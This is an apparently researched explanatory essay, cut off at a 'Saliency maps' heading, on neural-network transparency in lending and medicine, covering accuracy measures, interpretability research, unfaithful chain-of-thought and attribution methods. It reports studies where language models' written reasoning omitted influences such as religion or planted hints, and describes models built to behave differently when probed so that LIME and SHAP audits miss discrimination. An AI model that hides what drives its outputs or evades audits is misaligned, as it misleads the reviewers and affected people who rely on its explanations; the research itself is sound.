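# Transparency of neural network decisions in credit approval and medical recommendations, and the case for human oversight

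## How lenders and clinicians use model outputs

Credit scoring models and clinical prediction models are computer programs that use data about a person to produce an estimate. For a lender, this is usually the chance that an applicant will fail to repay. For a hospital, it may be the chance that a shadow on a scan is a tumour or that a patient on a ward will deteriorate overnight. Lenders have scored applicants by formula for decades, and physicians have long added up risk points at the bedside. Many newer models, especially neural networks, combine so many inputs in so many ways that even their developers often cannot explain a particular output. This has led to calls for transparency, meaning that people can learn how a model works or why it gave a certain output, and for human review, meaning that a person examines the output and can change it before it takes effect.

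The model's developer may work for the lender or hospital, or for an outside vendor. The lender or hospital decides how to use the model's output. A reviewer (an underwriter at a lender, a clinician at a hospital) may examine the individual case. The decision affects the applicant or patient, who usually has not seen the model or all of the data used.

### A loan application

When someone in the United States applies for a loan, the lender can request their file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing. FinRegLab, a US nonprofit, drew up its *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) in discussion with Citibank, JP Morgan Chase and other banks. The framework lists what a scoring model typically takes from such a file: whether the applicant has paid on time, how much of their available credit they use, how long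 they have had accounts, what kinds of accounts they have, and how many they have opened recently. The model uses this information to calculate a probability of default or a score that ranks the applicant against other borrowers. FICO and VantageScore, two of the most widely used general scores, run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means lower risk.

The score takes effect only once the lender attaches a rule to it. In FinRegLab's example, the lender automatically approves applicants who score 700 or more, rejects those below 600, and analyses the rest further. An underwriter may ask applicants in that middle band for payslips or bank statements. Some lending involves very little manual work. Upstart, a US company that supplies lenders with models, says more than 90% of its loans go through with no human intervention on its side, but this figure counts loans rather than applications, so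 it doesn't cover refusals.

The score also affects the terms. In FinRegLab's example, a borrower with a score of 760 gets a mortgage at 6% and one with a score of 660 gets 6.7%, which adds about $137 a month on a 30-year loan of $300,000. If the lender refuses our applicant, US law requires it to send her an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. Those reasons don't have to come from the model. Lenders also apply fixed rules, and may reject an applicant with a recent bankruptcy before their own model has scored her.

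### A scan and a patient record

In medicine, a doctor might send a man with a persistent cough for a chest scan. The hospital runs the images through a program, usually supplied by a vendor, that scores each suspicious area and marks its position. A radiologist examines the images, with or without the marks in view, and writes a report. The treating physician considers the report along with the man's history and symptoms, then recommends a biopsy, another scan in some months, or no further action. The patient accepts or declines the recommendation.

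Other clinical models use the patient's record instead of an image. A program on a ward might recalculate each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, whenever new blood results or vital signs arrive, and alert a nurse when the risk passes a threshold. Language models can summarize the record or suggest a diagnosis or treatment in full sentences.

A clinician usually makes the final decision about each patient, whereas a lender can let the score decide an application. But the model's output also affects the clinician's work. A low score may move a scan to the bottom of the day's pile, and when no alert fires, the clinician isn't prompted to look.

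In both medicine and lending, errors in either direction do harm. A missed tumour delays treatment for a patient who may have little time, and a false alarm can lead to a needless biopsy. A wrongly refused applicant misses out on a home or a car, and a wrongly approved one takes on a debt she can't repay. Lenders also can't see all of their mistakes, because they learn which borrowers defaulted but not which refused applicants would have repaid.

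The affected person cannot easily check the output either. A loan applicant cannot compare her file with those of people who got the loan, and most patients cannot read a scan. Errors may also affect some groups more than others. About a quarter of US adults have little or no traditional credit history, and FinRegLab notes that low-income people, younger adults and households of colour make up a disproportionate share of them. A model has less data on these applicants, and where lenders made few loans in a community, the records that developers use for the next model have the same gap. Medical models can have similar gaps if their training images come mostly from one hospital or one kind of patient.

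### How to measure a model's accuracy

The simplest measure of a model, the share of cases it gets right, is close to useless here. According to FinRegLab, fewer than 10% of borrowers worldwide fall behind on their loans, so a model that predicted repayment for everybody would be right more than 90% of the time but would never identify a defaulter. Developers therefore use other measures, which can be illustrated with an invented example. A model sorts 1,000 patients into three levels of risk, and 100 of them turn out to have the disease.

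| Predicted risk | Patients | With the disease | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 |

Suppose the hospital follows up everyone with a risk of 10% or more. This rule catches 90 of the 100 people with the disease, so its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it catches, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it leaves alone, is 54%, or 490 of 900. If the hospital raises the cut-off to 50%, sensitivity falls to 50% and specificity rises to 94%. The model is the same in both cases, and people should decide how many missed cancers to accept in order to spare healthy patients a follow-up.

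The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes a model's performance across all cut-offs. It is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one patient with the disease and one without. The model ranks the equivalent of 73,000 of them correctly, so its AUC is 0.81.

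A model is calibrated if its predicted percentages match how often the outcome occurs. This one is calibrated, since 40 of the 400 patients at "10%" have the disease, and the other two rows match as well. If every prediction were halved, to 25%, 5% and 1%, the ranking would stay the same and the AUC would still be 0.81, but every patient's risk would be twice the prediction. A physician weighing the danger of a biopsy against the danger of waiting needs the percentage itself to be right, and so does a lender setting an interest rate to cover expected losses. However, FinRegLab points out that credit scores provide only relative rankings, while the actual likelihood of default moves with the economy.

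### The model families and where they are in use

Logistic regression is the traditional method. The developer gives each input a weight, and the model adds the weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability *p*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

Lenders still use logistic regression widely, and many of physicians' risk calculators come from similar regression methods. If a logistic regression model gives each missed payment a weight of 0.7, every missed payment roughly doubles the odds of default (*e*^0.7 ≈ 2), whatever else is in the file. This fixed effect makes the model easy to follow but also limits it. Developers choose a small number of inputs that overlap little, and when different kinds of applicants need different weights, they build separate scorecards by hand, usually fewer than a dozen.

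A gradient-boosted model starts with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits such as "bankruptcy in the past seven years?". The training program adds a second tree to correct the errors of the first, then a third, sometimes continuing into the thousands, and the prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs. The effect of one input can depend on another. FinRegLab gives the example of a late payment on a card that the customer hardly uses, which may be a much weaker sign of trouble than a late payment on a card in frequent use. The European Central Bank found in workshops with some of the banks it supervises that tree-based models were the main type those banks used for credit scoring, but it cautions that the sample was too small to generalise to the whole sector.

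A neural network passes inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function, and passes the result to the next layer. The intermediate results, or latent features, are mixtures of inputs that training produces automatically. Banks have used neural networks extensively to detect fraud, and FinRegLab reports that some lenders also use them for underwriting, particularly with large and varied data. In medicine they are the standard tool for images, where the inputs are pixels and no developer could set useful weights by hand.

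Large language models are very large neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, and their output is text. Hospitals use them to draft visit notes and summarise records. None of the measures above applies directly to a paragraph of advice, because somebody must first decide which of its statements count as right. Consumer lenders have mostly avoided these models. FinRegLab wrote in April 2026 that banks do not widely use generative models for underwriting because of concerns that banks cannot manage the risks effectively. At the European workshops, which the ECB described in November 2025, no bank reported using generative AI for credit scoring, and banks named development time, cost and trustworthiness as obstacles.

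The transformer, the network design behind most language models, is already used to decide credit at scale. In *Your Spending Needs Attention*, Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) describe nuFormer, a transformer they built at the Brazilian digital bank Nubank that outputs a default score instead of text. They convert each of a customer's transactions into a short string of tokens: one for money in or out, one for the amount (in 21 bands), three for the date, and several for the description. They first trained the network to predict the next token in a customer's history, as a developer trains a language model on prose, and then to predict whether the customer would be 65 days late on a payment six months later.

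Nubank's earlier model used boosted trees on 291 conventional inputs. Combining the transformer with those inputs raised the AUC by 1.25% in relative terms. The paper gives no absolute figure, but a baseline of 0.80 would rise to 0.81. Braithwaite and colleagues say the gain is three times what usually accompanies a material business result. When they replaced their transformer with general-purpose language models, the results were somewhat worse and training took several times as long.

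Nubank runs nuFormer for all its customers in one market, more than 100 million people. American Banker's *Nubank reports 45% revenue increase in latest earnings* dates nuFormer's launch for underwriting in Brazil to late 2025. Nubank's *Nu Holdings Ltd. Reports First Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026) says that by May 2026 it was in use for credit cards in Brazil and Mexico and for unsecured loans in Brazil. In Brazil, the bank's systems priced and approved each personal loan request in under a second. If the company's own statements are accurate, no person examines the individual loan before approval.

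Evidence from other companies is more limited. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) trained transformers at the financial company Revolut on 24 billion events from 26 million user records, including payments and app navigation. The largest version beat Revolut's existing credit-scoring model by 12.4% on AUC. That margin is much larger than Nubank's, but it comes from tests on stored data, again with no baseline figure, and does not establish that Revolut uses the output in lending decisions. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow, lists other transaction models from Visa and the fraud-detection company Featurespace, but gives no evidence that they are used to decide loans.

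These models change which inputs a lender has to explain. A conventional input, such as average monthly spending, has a name that the lender can put in a letter. Once nuFormer was working, Braithwaite and colleagues found they could drop 90% of the hand-made transaction inputs it had made redundant without losing accuracy. The network instead uses a long list of unnamed numbers that summarise the customer's history.

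### What people mean by transparency

People who ask for a transparent model may want different information. FinRegLab acknowledges in its 2026 framework that no one definition or metric of transparency fits all circumstances, because bank staff, regulators and borrowers need to know different things at different times. FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021) distinguished understanding how a model was developed from understanding how it assessed a particular applicant. Understanding how the finished model behaves in general is different from both.

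Knowledge of how a model was developed covers the data, the developers' choices and the tests. A hospital about to buy a scan-reading program wants to know which patients the vendor tested it on and whether they resemble its own. Even a simple model's development can be opaque. FinRegLab gives the example of a developer who has four similar measures of a customer's highest card limit and puts two of them into a logistic regression. Anyone can read the weights, but developers generally keep poor records of what they left out, and they may not know what risk the two chosen measures capture.

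A bank's risk staff or a banking supervisor can use knowledge of a model's general behaviour to check, for instance, whether higher debt ever lowers the predicted risk, and for whom. They can read the answer directly from a short regression formula, but they have to run experiments on a model with thousands of decision trees or millions of network weights, even if they can inspect every weight.

The refused applicant and the man with the cough need to know why the model produced its output in their own case. A vendor can publish excellent test results without answering that question. An AUC of 0.81 measures how well the model ranked patients across 90,000 pairs, but a clinician can't tell from it why one of those patients received a risk of 50%.

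## Why developers cannot trace a network's output to reasons

A developer with access to a neural network can repeat every step of its arithmetic. This is enough to explain the output of a very small network, but not of networks as large as those that lenders and hospitals use.

### A network small enough to read

Consider an invented network that scores credit applicants from two inputs. Card utilisation, *u*, is the share of her credit limit that the applicant is using, from 0 to 1. Recent delinquency, *d*, is 1 if she has recently fallen behind on a payment and 0 if she hasn't. The network has two units, *h*₁ and *h*₂, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero:

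*h*₁ = max(0, *u* + *d* − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, *u* − *d*)

risk = 0.3 + 0.6*h*₁ − 0.2*h*₂

Suppose the applicant uses 90% of her limit and has a recent delinquency. Then *h*₁ is 0.9, *h*₂ is 0, and her risk is 0.3 + 0.54 = 0.84. If she had no delinquency, *h*₁ would be 0, *h*₂ would be 0.9, and her risk would be 0.3 − 0.18 = 0.12.

The network reduces to 0.3 + 0.6*u* for an applicant with a delinquency and to 0.3 − 0.2*u* for one without. Higher utilisation therefore raises the predicted risk of an applicant who has missed a payment and lowers it for one who hasn't. Real data could contain this pattern if people who used their cards heavily and always paid turned out safer than people who hardly used them. No single weight shows the change of direction, because utilisation enters both units with the same weight, +1, and its effect depends on which unit is above zero.

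It is also unclear how much each input contributed to the result:

| | No card use | 90% card use |
|---|---|---|
| No delinquency | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Delinquency | 0.30 | 0.84 |

From a starting risk of 0.30, a delinquency alone changes nothing and heavy card use alone lowers the risk by 0.18, but the two together raise it by 0.54. These figures don't determine how much of the 0.54 increase is due to the delinquency. A developer who wants to divide the increase between the two factors needs an additional rule, such as Shapley values.

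Even so, a person can understand this network completely because it is tiny. The developer can write down both formulas and tell the applicant that her card use counted against her because she had recently missed a payment.

### Scaling up to millions of weights

A network with 200 inputs and two layers of 1,000 units has about 1.2 million weights: 200,000 into the first layer, a million between the layers and 1,000 into the output. If its units work like the ones above, the developer can still simplify the calculation for one applicant by finding which units are above zero and ignoring the rest, which leaves a single weighted sum of the 200 inputs.

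However, that sum applies only to applicants who activate the same set of units. The small network has two formulas, one for each value of *d*. A network with 2,000 units could have an enormous number of formulas, and two applicants with similar files may fall under different ones. An input that raises the risk in one formula may lower it in another, as utilisation does above. The formula also describes only small changes to the applicant's file. If she paid off half her card debt, some units might switch on or off, and a different formula would apply.

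Such a network can be opaque even though its developer can see every number in it. This access lets her reproduce a disputed score exactly, or change one input and run the calculation again. But a printout of 1.2 million multiplications doesn't give the applicant a reason they could understand or dispute. To provide one, the developer has to leave out most of the calculation. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) points out that any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. A short explanation that fits most applicants may therefore be wrong for the one who asked for it.

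Units in trained networks rarely stand for something a person could name. If each one did, the developer could more easily trace a score to reasons, for example by reporting that the unit for unstable income had raised it.

### Why units rarely have clear meanings

A training program, not the developer, sets a network's weights. The program starts with random weights and uses records of past borrowers whose outcomes are known. It compares each prediction with the outcome and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats this many times. The error depends only on predictions and outcomes. If two sets of weights predict equally well, training doesn't favor the one whose intermediate steps a person could describe, unless the developer designs it to.

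Training can also produce networks that represent more concepts than they have units. Researchers call this superposition. As a simple illustration, suppose a network has two units with which to represent three facts about a borrower:

| Fact | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Moved house recently | 1 | 0 |
| Has seasonal income | 0 | 1 |
| Opened several accounts | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a credit network uses two units to represent three facts about a borrower. The first unit activates if the borrower moved house, the second if the borrower has seasonal income, and both if the borrower opened several accounts. The network then can't distinguish a borrower who opened several accounts from one who moved house and has seasonal income, but this reduces accuracy only slightly if few borrowers are in the latter position. A developer who examines the first unit finds that it responds to both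 house moves and new accounts. If she looks for the unit that represents new accounts, she finds that both units do, and that each also represents another fact.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the neurons (units) of language models typically perform many seemingly unrelated functions, and that superposition is thought to be part of the cause. So switching off a single neuron isn't a clean test of what it does, because several concepts may change at once.

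### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even a complete account of one network might not explain much about the applicant, because another network could be just as accurate and use different inputs. Researchers call this model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) traces it partly to developers' choices, such as which inputs to include, and partly to randomness in training. Another cause is underspecification, where the data contain too little information to determine what the model should learn.

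Suppose that 98% of applicants in the lender's records either have both a recent delinquency and a recent application to another lender, or have neither. A second network that was like the small credit network but used the recent application in place of the delinquency would give those 98% exactly the same scores, and its overall accuracy could be almost the same. But an applicant who uses 90% of her limit and has a recent delinquency but no recent application to another lender would get a risk of 0.84 from one network and 0.12 from the other. The lender may have too few such applicants in its records to tell which network is right.

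Similar differences can arise by chance when developers train the same network twice. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained 100 networks in each of many settings. Within a setting, the networks had the same design and data and differed only in random choices, such as the starting weights or the order of the training examples. Average accuracy hardly depended on which choice the researchers varied. On images of handwritten digits, for example, it stayed between 95.4% and 95.9%.

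The best networks nevertheless disagreed on some individual cases. Even when two networks gave the same answer, their attributions (calculations that divide one output among the inputs) could highlight different inputs. In the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the least agreement about which inputs mattered most. None of the five datasets involved credit or medicine, and Apicella and colleagues caution that different attributions don't prove that two networks work differently inside.

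Other researchers have found the same problem in credit data and across different kinds of model. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* describes a test with 10,000 simulated credit scores, in which several types of model all had low error but attributions ranked the inputs differently. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 pairwise model comparisons across 24 datasets, in which tree-based and linear models had systematically different attributions even when their predictions were identical. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recounts a 2020 example in which two credit-scoring models made the same prediction for every applicant in the data, but gender influenced one while the other used income and tax history.

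*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) illustrates how equally accurate models could rate the same patient as low, medium or high risk, so that one would point to monitoring and another to intensive care. The paper also finds that these conflicts become less frequent when a larger model improves accuracy. While such conflicts remain, a lender that retrains its model may refuse an applicant it would have approved the month before, even though nothing in her file has changed.

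### What researchers can recover from inside a model

Researchers have made some progress in tracing the internal workings of language models. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a method called circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. To get around superposition, they trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made up of 30 million units called features. Only a small share of the features are active at any time, so each can have a narrower meaning than a neuron. The researchers label a feature by looking at passages of text that activate it.

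For a given prompt, researchers calculate how strongly the active features in a substitute model influence one another and the output, then diagram the most important connections. The diagram is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the substitute doesn't reproduce it exactly. To test the hypothesis, they suppress features inside the original model and check whether its output changes as predicted.

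In one test, the prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which one other symptom a clinician should ask about, the model answered "visual disturbances". In the diagram, features for the pregnancy and the blood pressure strongly activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. The preeclampsia features activated features for other symptoms of the condition, including disturbed vision. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active.

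When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those gallbladder and bile duct disorders. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram alone because it shows that the features affected the answer.

The researchers chose the preeclampsia case because it was simple, with textbook symptoms. In another case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The diagram included features for heart failure and for a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two conditions. They say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. It also doesn't explain how the model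 selects which earlier words to use. They warn that the preeclampsia case doesn't justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' internal representations of drugs group better by medical specialty than by how the drugs work. Maps of these representations can help developers decide which layers to modify, but they don't explain a particular recommendation.

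In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each layer, a language model holds its intermediate results in a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers calculated how a small change in *h* at a given layer affects the numbers in the final layer, from which the model computes its next word. They averaged this effect over positions in 1,000 texts:

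*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(given layer)

They can then take *h* from a new prompt, multiply it by *J*, and apply the model's output step. The result is a ranked list of words that this intermediate state tends to make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt that asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens before the model answered "8". When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". In another example, a user mentioned taking a dose of medication without seeming to realise it was dangerous, and "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared in the lens while the model was still processing the message.

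These patterns make up a small part of the model's activity but have a large effect on what it can report. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of each concept into a part that the lens can express and a remainder. The lens part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variation. When they swapped that part for another concept's lens part, the new concept entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

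The part of the model's activity that the lens captures never accounted for more than 10% of the total variation. When the researchers removed the most active contents of that part, multi-step reasoning fell to near zero, but the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. A model might therefore classify a patient's message using mostly activity that the lens doesn't capture.

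The lens has other limits. It lists single words, so it can miss a concept that has no one-word name, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three relate. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, especially in roughly the first third of the layers. The method also works only on models that output words. A network that outputs only a default score, as Nubank's does, has no words for the lens to rank.

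### Why written reasoning is not a record of the computation

Developers can have a language model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The model generates this text as it generates any other, one piece at a time, and nothing in the process transcribes the network's calculations. A physician who reads the chain of thought may therefore be wrong to assume that it describes how the model reached its recommendation.

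Lindsey and colleagues found a clear example when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some features estimated the sum while others computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers suggest that the model learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

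A model's written reasoning can still affect its answer, because each word it writes becomes an input to the words that follow. On a hard problem, the model may need the written steps to reach the answer. Even then, the text can omit something that influenced the result.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested for such omissions in lending by having language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. They compared decisions on pairs of applications that differed in one respect. With Claude Sonnet 4, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion raised the approval rate for members of minority religions by 3.7 percentage points, but the model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Some decisions may have flipped for other reasons, such as chance variation between runs, so the 12.4% is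 only a rough guide to how often the model left out a real influence. In one pair, the model's reasoning treated a debt-to-income ratio as decisive against one applicant but said good credit outweighed the same ratio for the other. A reviewer who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect that religion mattered.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2025, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to give its answer with up to five reasoning steps and, for each step, quote the words in the question that supported it. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. If a step had been necessary to the answer, removing its evidence should have changed the answer.

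Removing a single step changed the model's answer only about 10% of the time. The models had answered 86–92% of the original questions correctly, and their average accuracy fell by one to five points. These results are weaker evidence against the written reasoning than they may seem, because a case description often contains several clues to the same diagnosis. A model could use all of them and still give the same answer when one is missing. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps can't detect such combinations and gives only a lower bound on their influence.

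They also found that removing evidence corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong, which they interpret as likely, but not definitive, evidence that many steps were rationalisations. However, ChatGPT-5's correction rate is based on only the eight original questions it got wrong, and for the other two models, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers' other main experiment is more convincing. They added a line to each question saying that a particular wrong option was correct, then checked whether the models followed it and whether their explanations mentioned it.

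| Model | Chose the suggested wrong answer | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The hint clearly changed the answers, and most explanations gave medical arguments for the wrong option without mentioning the hint. The software that searched for mentions may have missed subtle ones, although it agreed with the researchers' judgement in the samples they checked. A subtler influence, making option B the correct answer to every example question, rarely led the models to choose B wrongly on the next one. Researchers had found in 2023 that models were vulnerable to this kind of pattern, so newer models may be less vulnerable, or the exam questions may have been too easy to reveal the problem.

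Researchers disagree about how much hint tests prove. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply arguing that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and a 2026 paper arguing that measured faithfulness depends on the classifier used to judge it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) considers the evidence-removal test the closest existing attempt at measuring faithfulness in medicine, but notes that it was small and limited to multiple-choice questions. The paper recommends extending the method to cases where the model has to propose possible diagnoses in its own words. It also observes that people grading a model's reasoning with checklists can verify what the model wrote, but not why. Similarly, a physician who checks the text against the patient's record can confirm that the potassium level is correct,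 but not that it affected the recommendation.

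## Calculating which inputs drove a decision

A developer who can't read reasons from a network's weights can still change the inputs, run the network again and see how the output changes. The main tools lenders use to find reasons for a score work this way. Most produce an attribution, which gives each input a share of the output.

The small credit network from the previous section is a convenient test case, because a reader can check every step by hand. It calculates risk from card utilisation, *u*, and recent delinquency, *d*:

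risk = 0.3 + 0.6 × max(0, *u* + *d* − 1) − 0.2 × max(0, *u* − *d*)

The applicant uses 90% of her limit and has a recent delinquency, so her risk is 0.84. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose risk is 0.5 or more.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based a method called SHAP on these values. Their software package of the same name became the most popular tool of its kind.

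The developer first chooses a reference, such as an approved applicant who uses half of her credit limit and has no delinquency. The network gives this person a risk of 0.20. Our applicant's risk is 0.64 higher, and the method divides that 0.64 between the two inputs.

To calculate Shapley values, the software starts with the reference inputs and changes them to the applicant's values one at a time. Adding the delinquency first raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.60, and increasing utilisation to 90% then raises it to 0.84. In the opposite order, the higher utilisation lowers the risk from 0.20 to 0.12, and the delinquency then raises it to 0.84. Each input's Shapley value is the average change in risk it produces across the two orders.

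| Order | Effect of delinquency | Effect of utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency first | +0.40 | +0.24 |
| Utilisation first | +0.72 | −0.08 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.56 | +0.08 |

For a model with *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is:

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The second bracket is the effect of adding *i* once the inputs in *S* are in place. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs there are two possible orders, so each counts for half.

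The number of sets doubles with each additional input. A model with 200 inputs would need about 10⁶⁰ runs, so the software estimates the values from a sample or uses a shortcut designed for a particular type of model.

Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values because no other way of dividing a decision among its inputs has three reasonable properties. The shares add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for the reference. A missing input gets no share. And if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share doesn't fall. However, the proof assumes that the developer has already chosen what replaces an input when the software removes it, so it doesn't determine which reference is right.

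### How the reference changes the leading reason

The lender could instead compare the applicant with someone it barely approved, who uses 20% of her limit, also has a recent delinquency, and has a risk of 0.42. Because both women have a delinquency, the delinquency can't explain any of the difference between their risks, and the whole difference, also 0.42, is attributed to utilisation.

| Reference | Risk of reference | Share of delinquency | Share of utilisation |
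|---|---|---|---|
| 50% utilisation, no delinquency | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| 20% utilisation, delinquency | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |

The leading reason is the delinquency in one case and card utilisation in the other, although the applicant and the network are the same. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the applicant with different people. If the lender used those two people as the reference group, the software would average the results and produce a near tie, with 0.28 for the delinquency and 0.25 for utilisation.

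Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) explain in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* that official US guidance on adverse action notices lets lenders compare an applicant with either the average of all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. Two lenders with identical models could therefore follow this guidance and still arrive at different main reasons.

The delinquency's share in the table is zero only because the reference has a delinquency too. Without the delinquency, the applicant's risk would be 0.12 and the lender would approve her.

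When inputs are correlated, the choice of how to handle a missing input also affects the shares. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages the model's predictions over people who resemble the applicant on the remaining inputs. This can give a share to an input that the model ignores. Suppose a model uses only delinquency, but people who use most of their credit limit are often delinquent. Learning that an applicant uses 90% of her limit raises the expected prediction, so utilisation receives a share. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier papers that showed this version of SHAP giving large shares to irrelevant inputs.

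To simplify the calculation, developers often assume that the inputs are independent and replace the omitted ones with values from the reference group, regardless of the applicant's other inputs. This avoids attributing the decision to inputs the model doesn't use, but it can create impossible combinations, such as an applicant who has no credit cards but uses 90% of her card limit. Such cases don't appear in the training data, so the model's output for them may mean very little.

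### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is a method for models, such as neural networks, in which software can calculate how steeply the output rises or falls with each input. For an applicant *x* and a single reference *r*, the share of input *j* is:

*IGⱼ* = (*xⱼ* − *rⱼ*) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*/∂*xⱼ* at *r* + *α*(*x* − *r*)] d*α*

The software moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the reference values to the applicant's. It measures the slope of the output with respect to input *j* along the way, then multiplies the average slope by the total change in that input.

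With the first reference, utilisation rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while delinquency rises from 0 to 1. The network's first unit switches on 36% of the way along the line, and the second switches off at 83%. The average slope for utilisation is therefore 0.6 × 0.64 − 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.22, and its share is 0.22 × 0.4, or about 0.09. For delinquency, the average slope is 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.55, which is also its share because delinquency changes by 1. The two shares again add up to 0.64 and are close to the Shapley values of 0.08 and 0.56.

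The method needs far fewer calculations than computing an exact Shapley value. Bilodeau and colleagues used 20 steps along the line in their experiments. But most points on the line again describe people who couldn't exist, since an applicant can't be 40% delinquent.

The result also depends heavily on the reference here. An input with the same value as the reference always gets zero, because the first factor in the formula is zero. Developers often use an all-black image as the reference, so black pixels in a scan get no share, however much the network relies on them. A collapsed lung appears as an unusually dark area on a chest X-ray, so a black reference could understate its importance.

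### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces the complicated model with a simple one that is roughly right near the applicant. The software generates artificial applicants, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to those who resemble the real applicant. It then fits a linear formula *g* to these results by minimising

*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*)

where *L* is the error of *g* as a substitute for the model *f*, *π* is the weighting by similarity, and *Ω* is a penalty for using too many inputs. The weights in the fitted formula are the explanation.

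The developer has to decide which artificial applicants count as similar. If they all have a delinquency, the small network reduces to 0.3 + 0.6*u*, and LIME gives utilisation a weight of 0.6. If half of them have no delinquency and the software counts all the applicants equally, the weight for utilisation falls to 0.2, the average of +0.6 and −0.2, even though no applicant's risk changes at that rate. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME because its developers chose the weighting by rule of thumb. They also show that, with one particular weighting, the same regression calculates Shapley values.

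Because LIME and many Shapley tools rely on artificial applicants, a dishonest developer can exploit them. The developer could write a program that discriminates against real applicants but switches to a harmless formula whenever an application looks artificial, so that the tools mostly explain the harmless formula. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built such models in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. The models' decisions on real cases depended on race or gender, but the explanations often named an irrelevant input as the most important. An auditor who receives only the explanations therefore can't rule out discrimination.

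### Saliency maps

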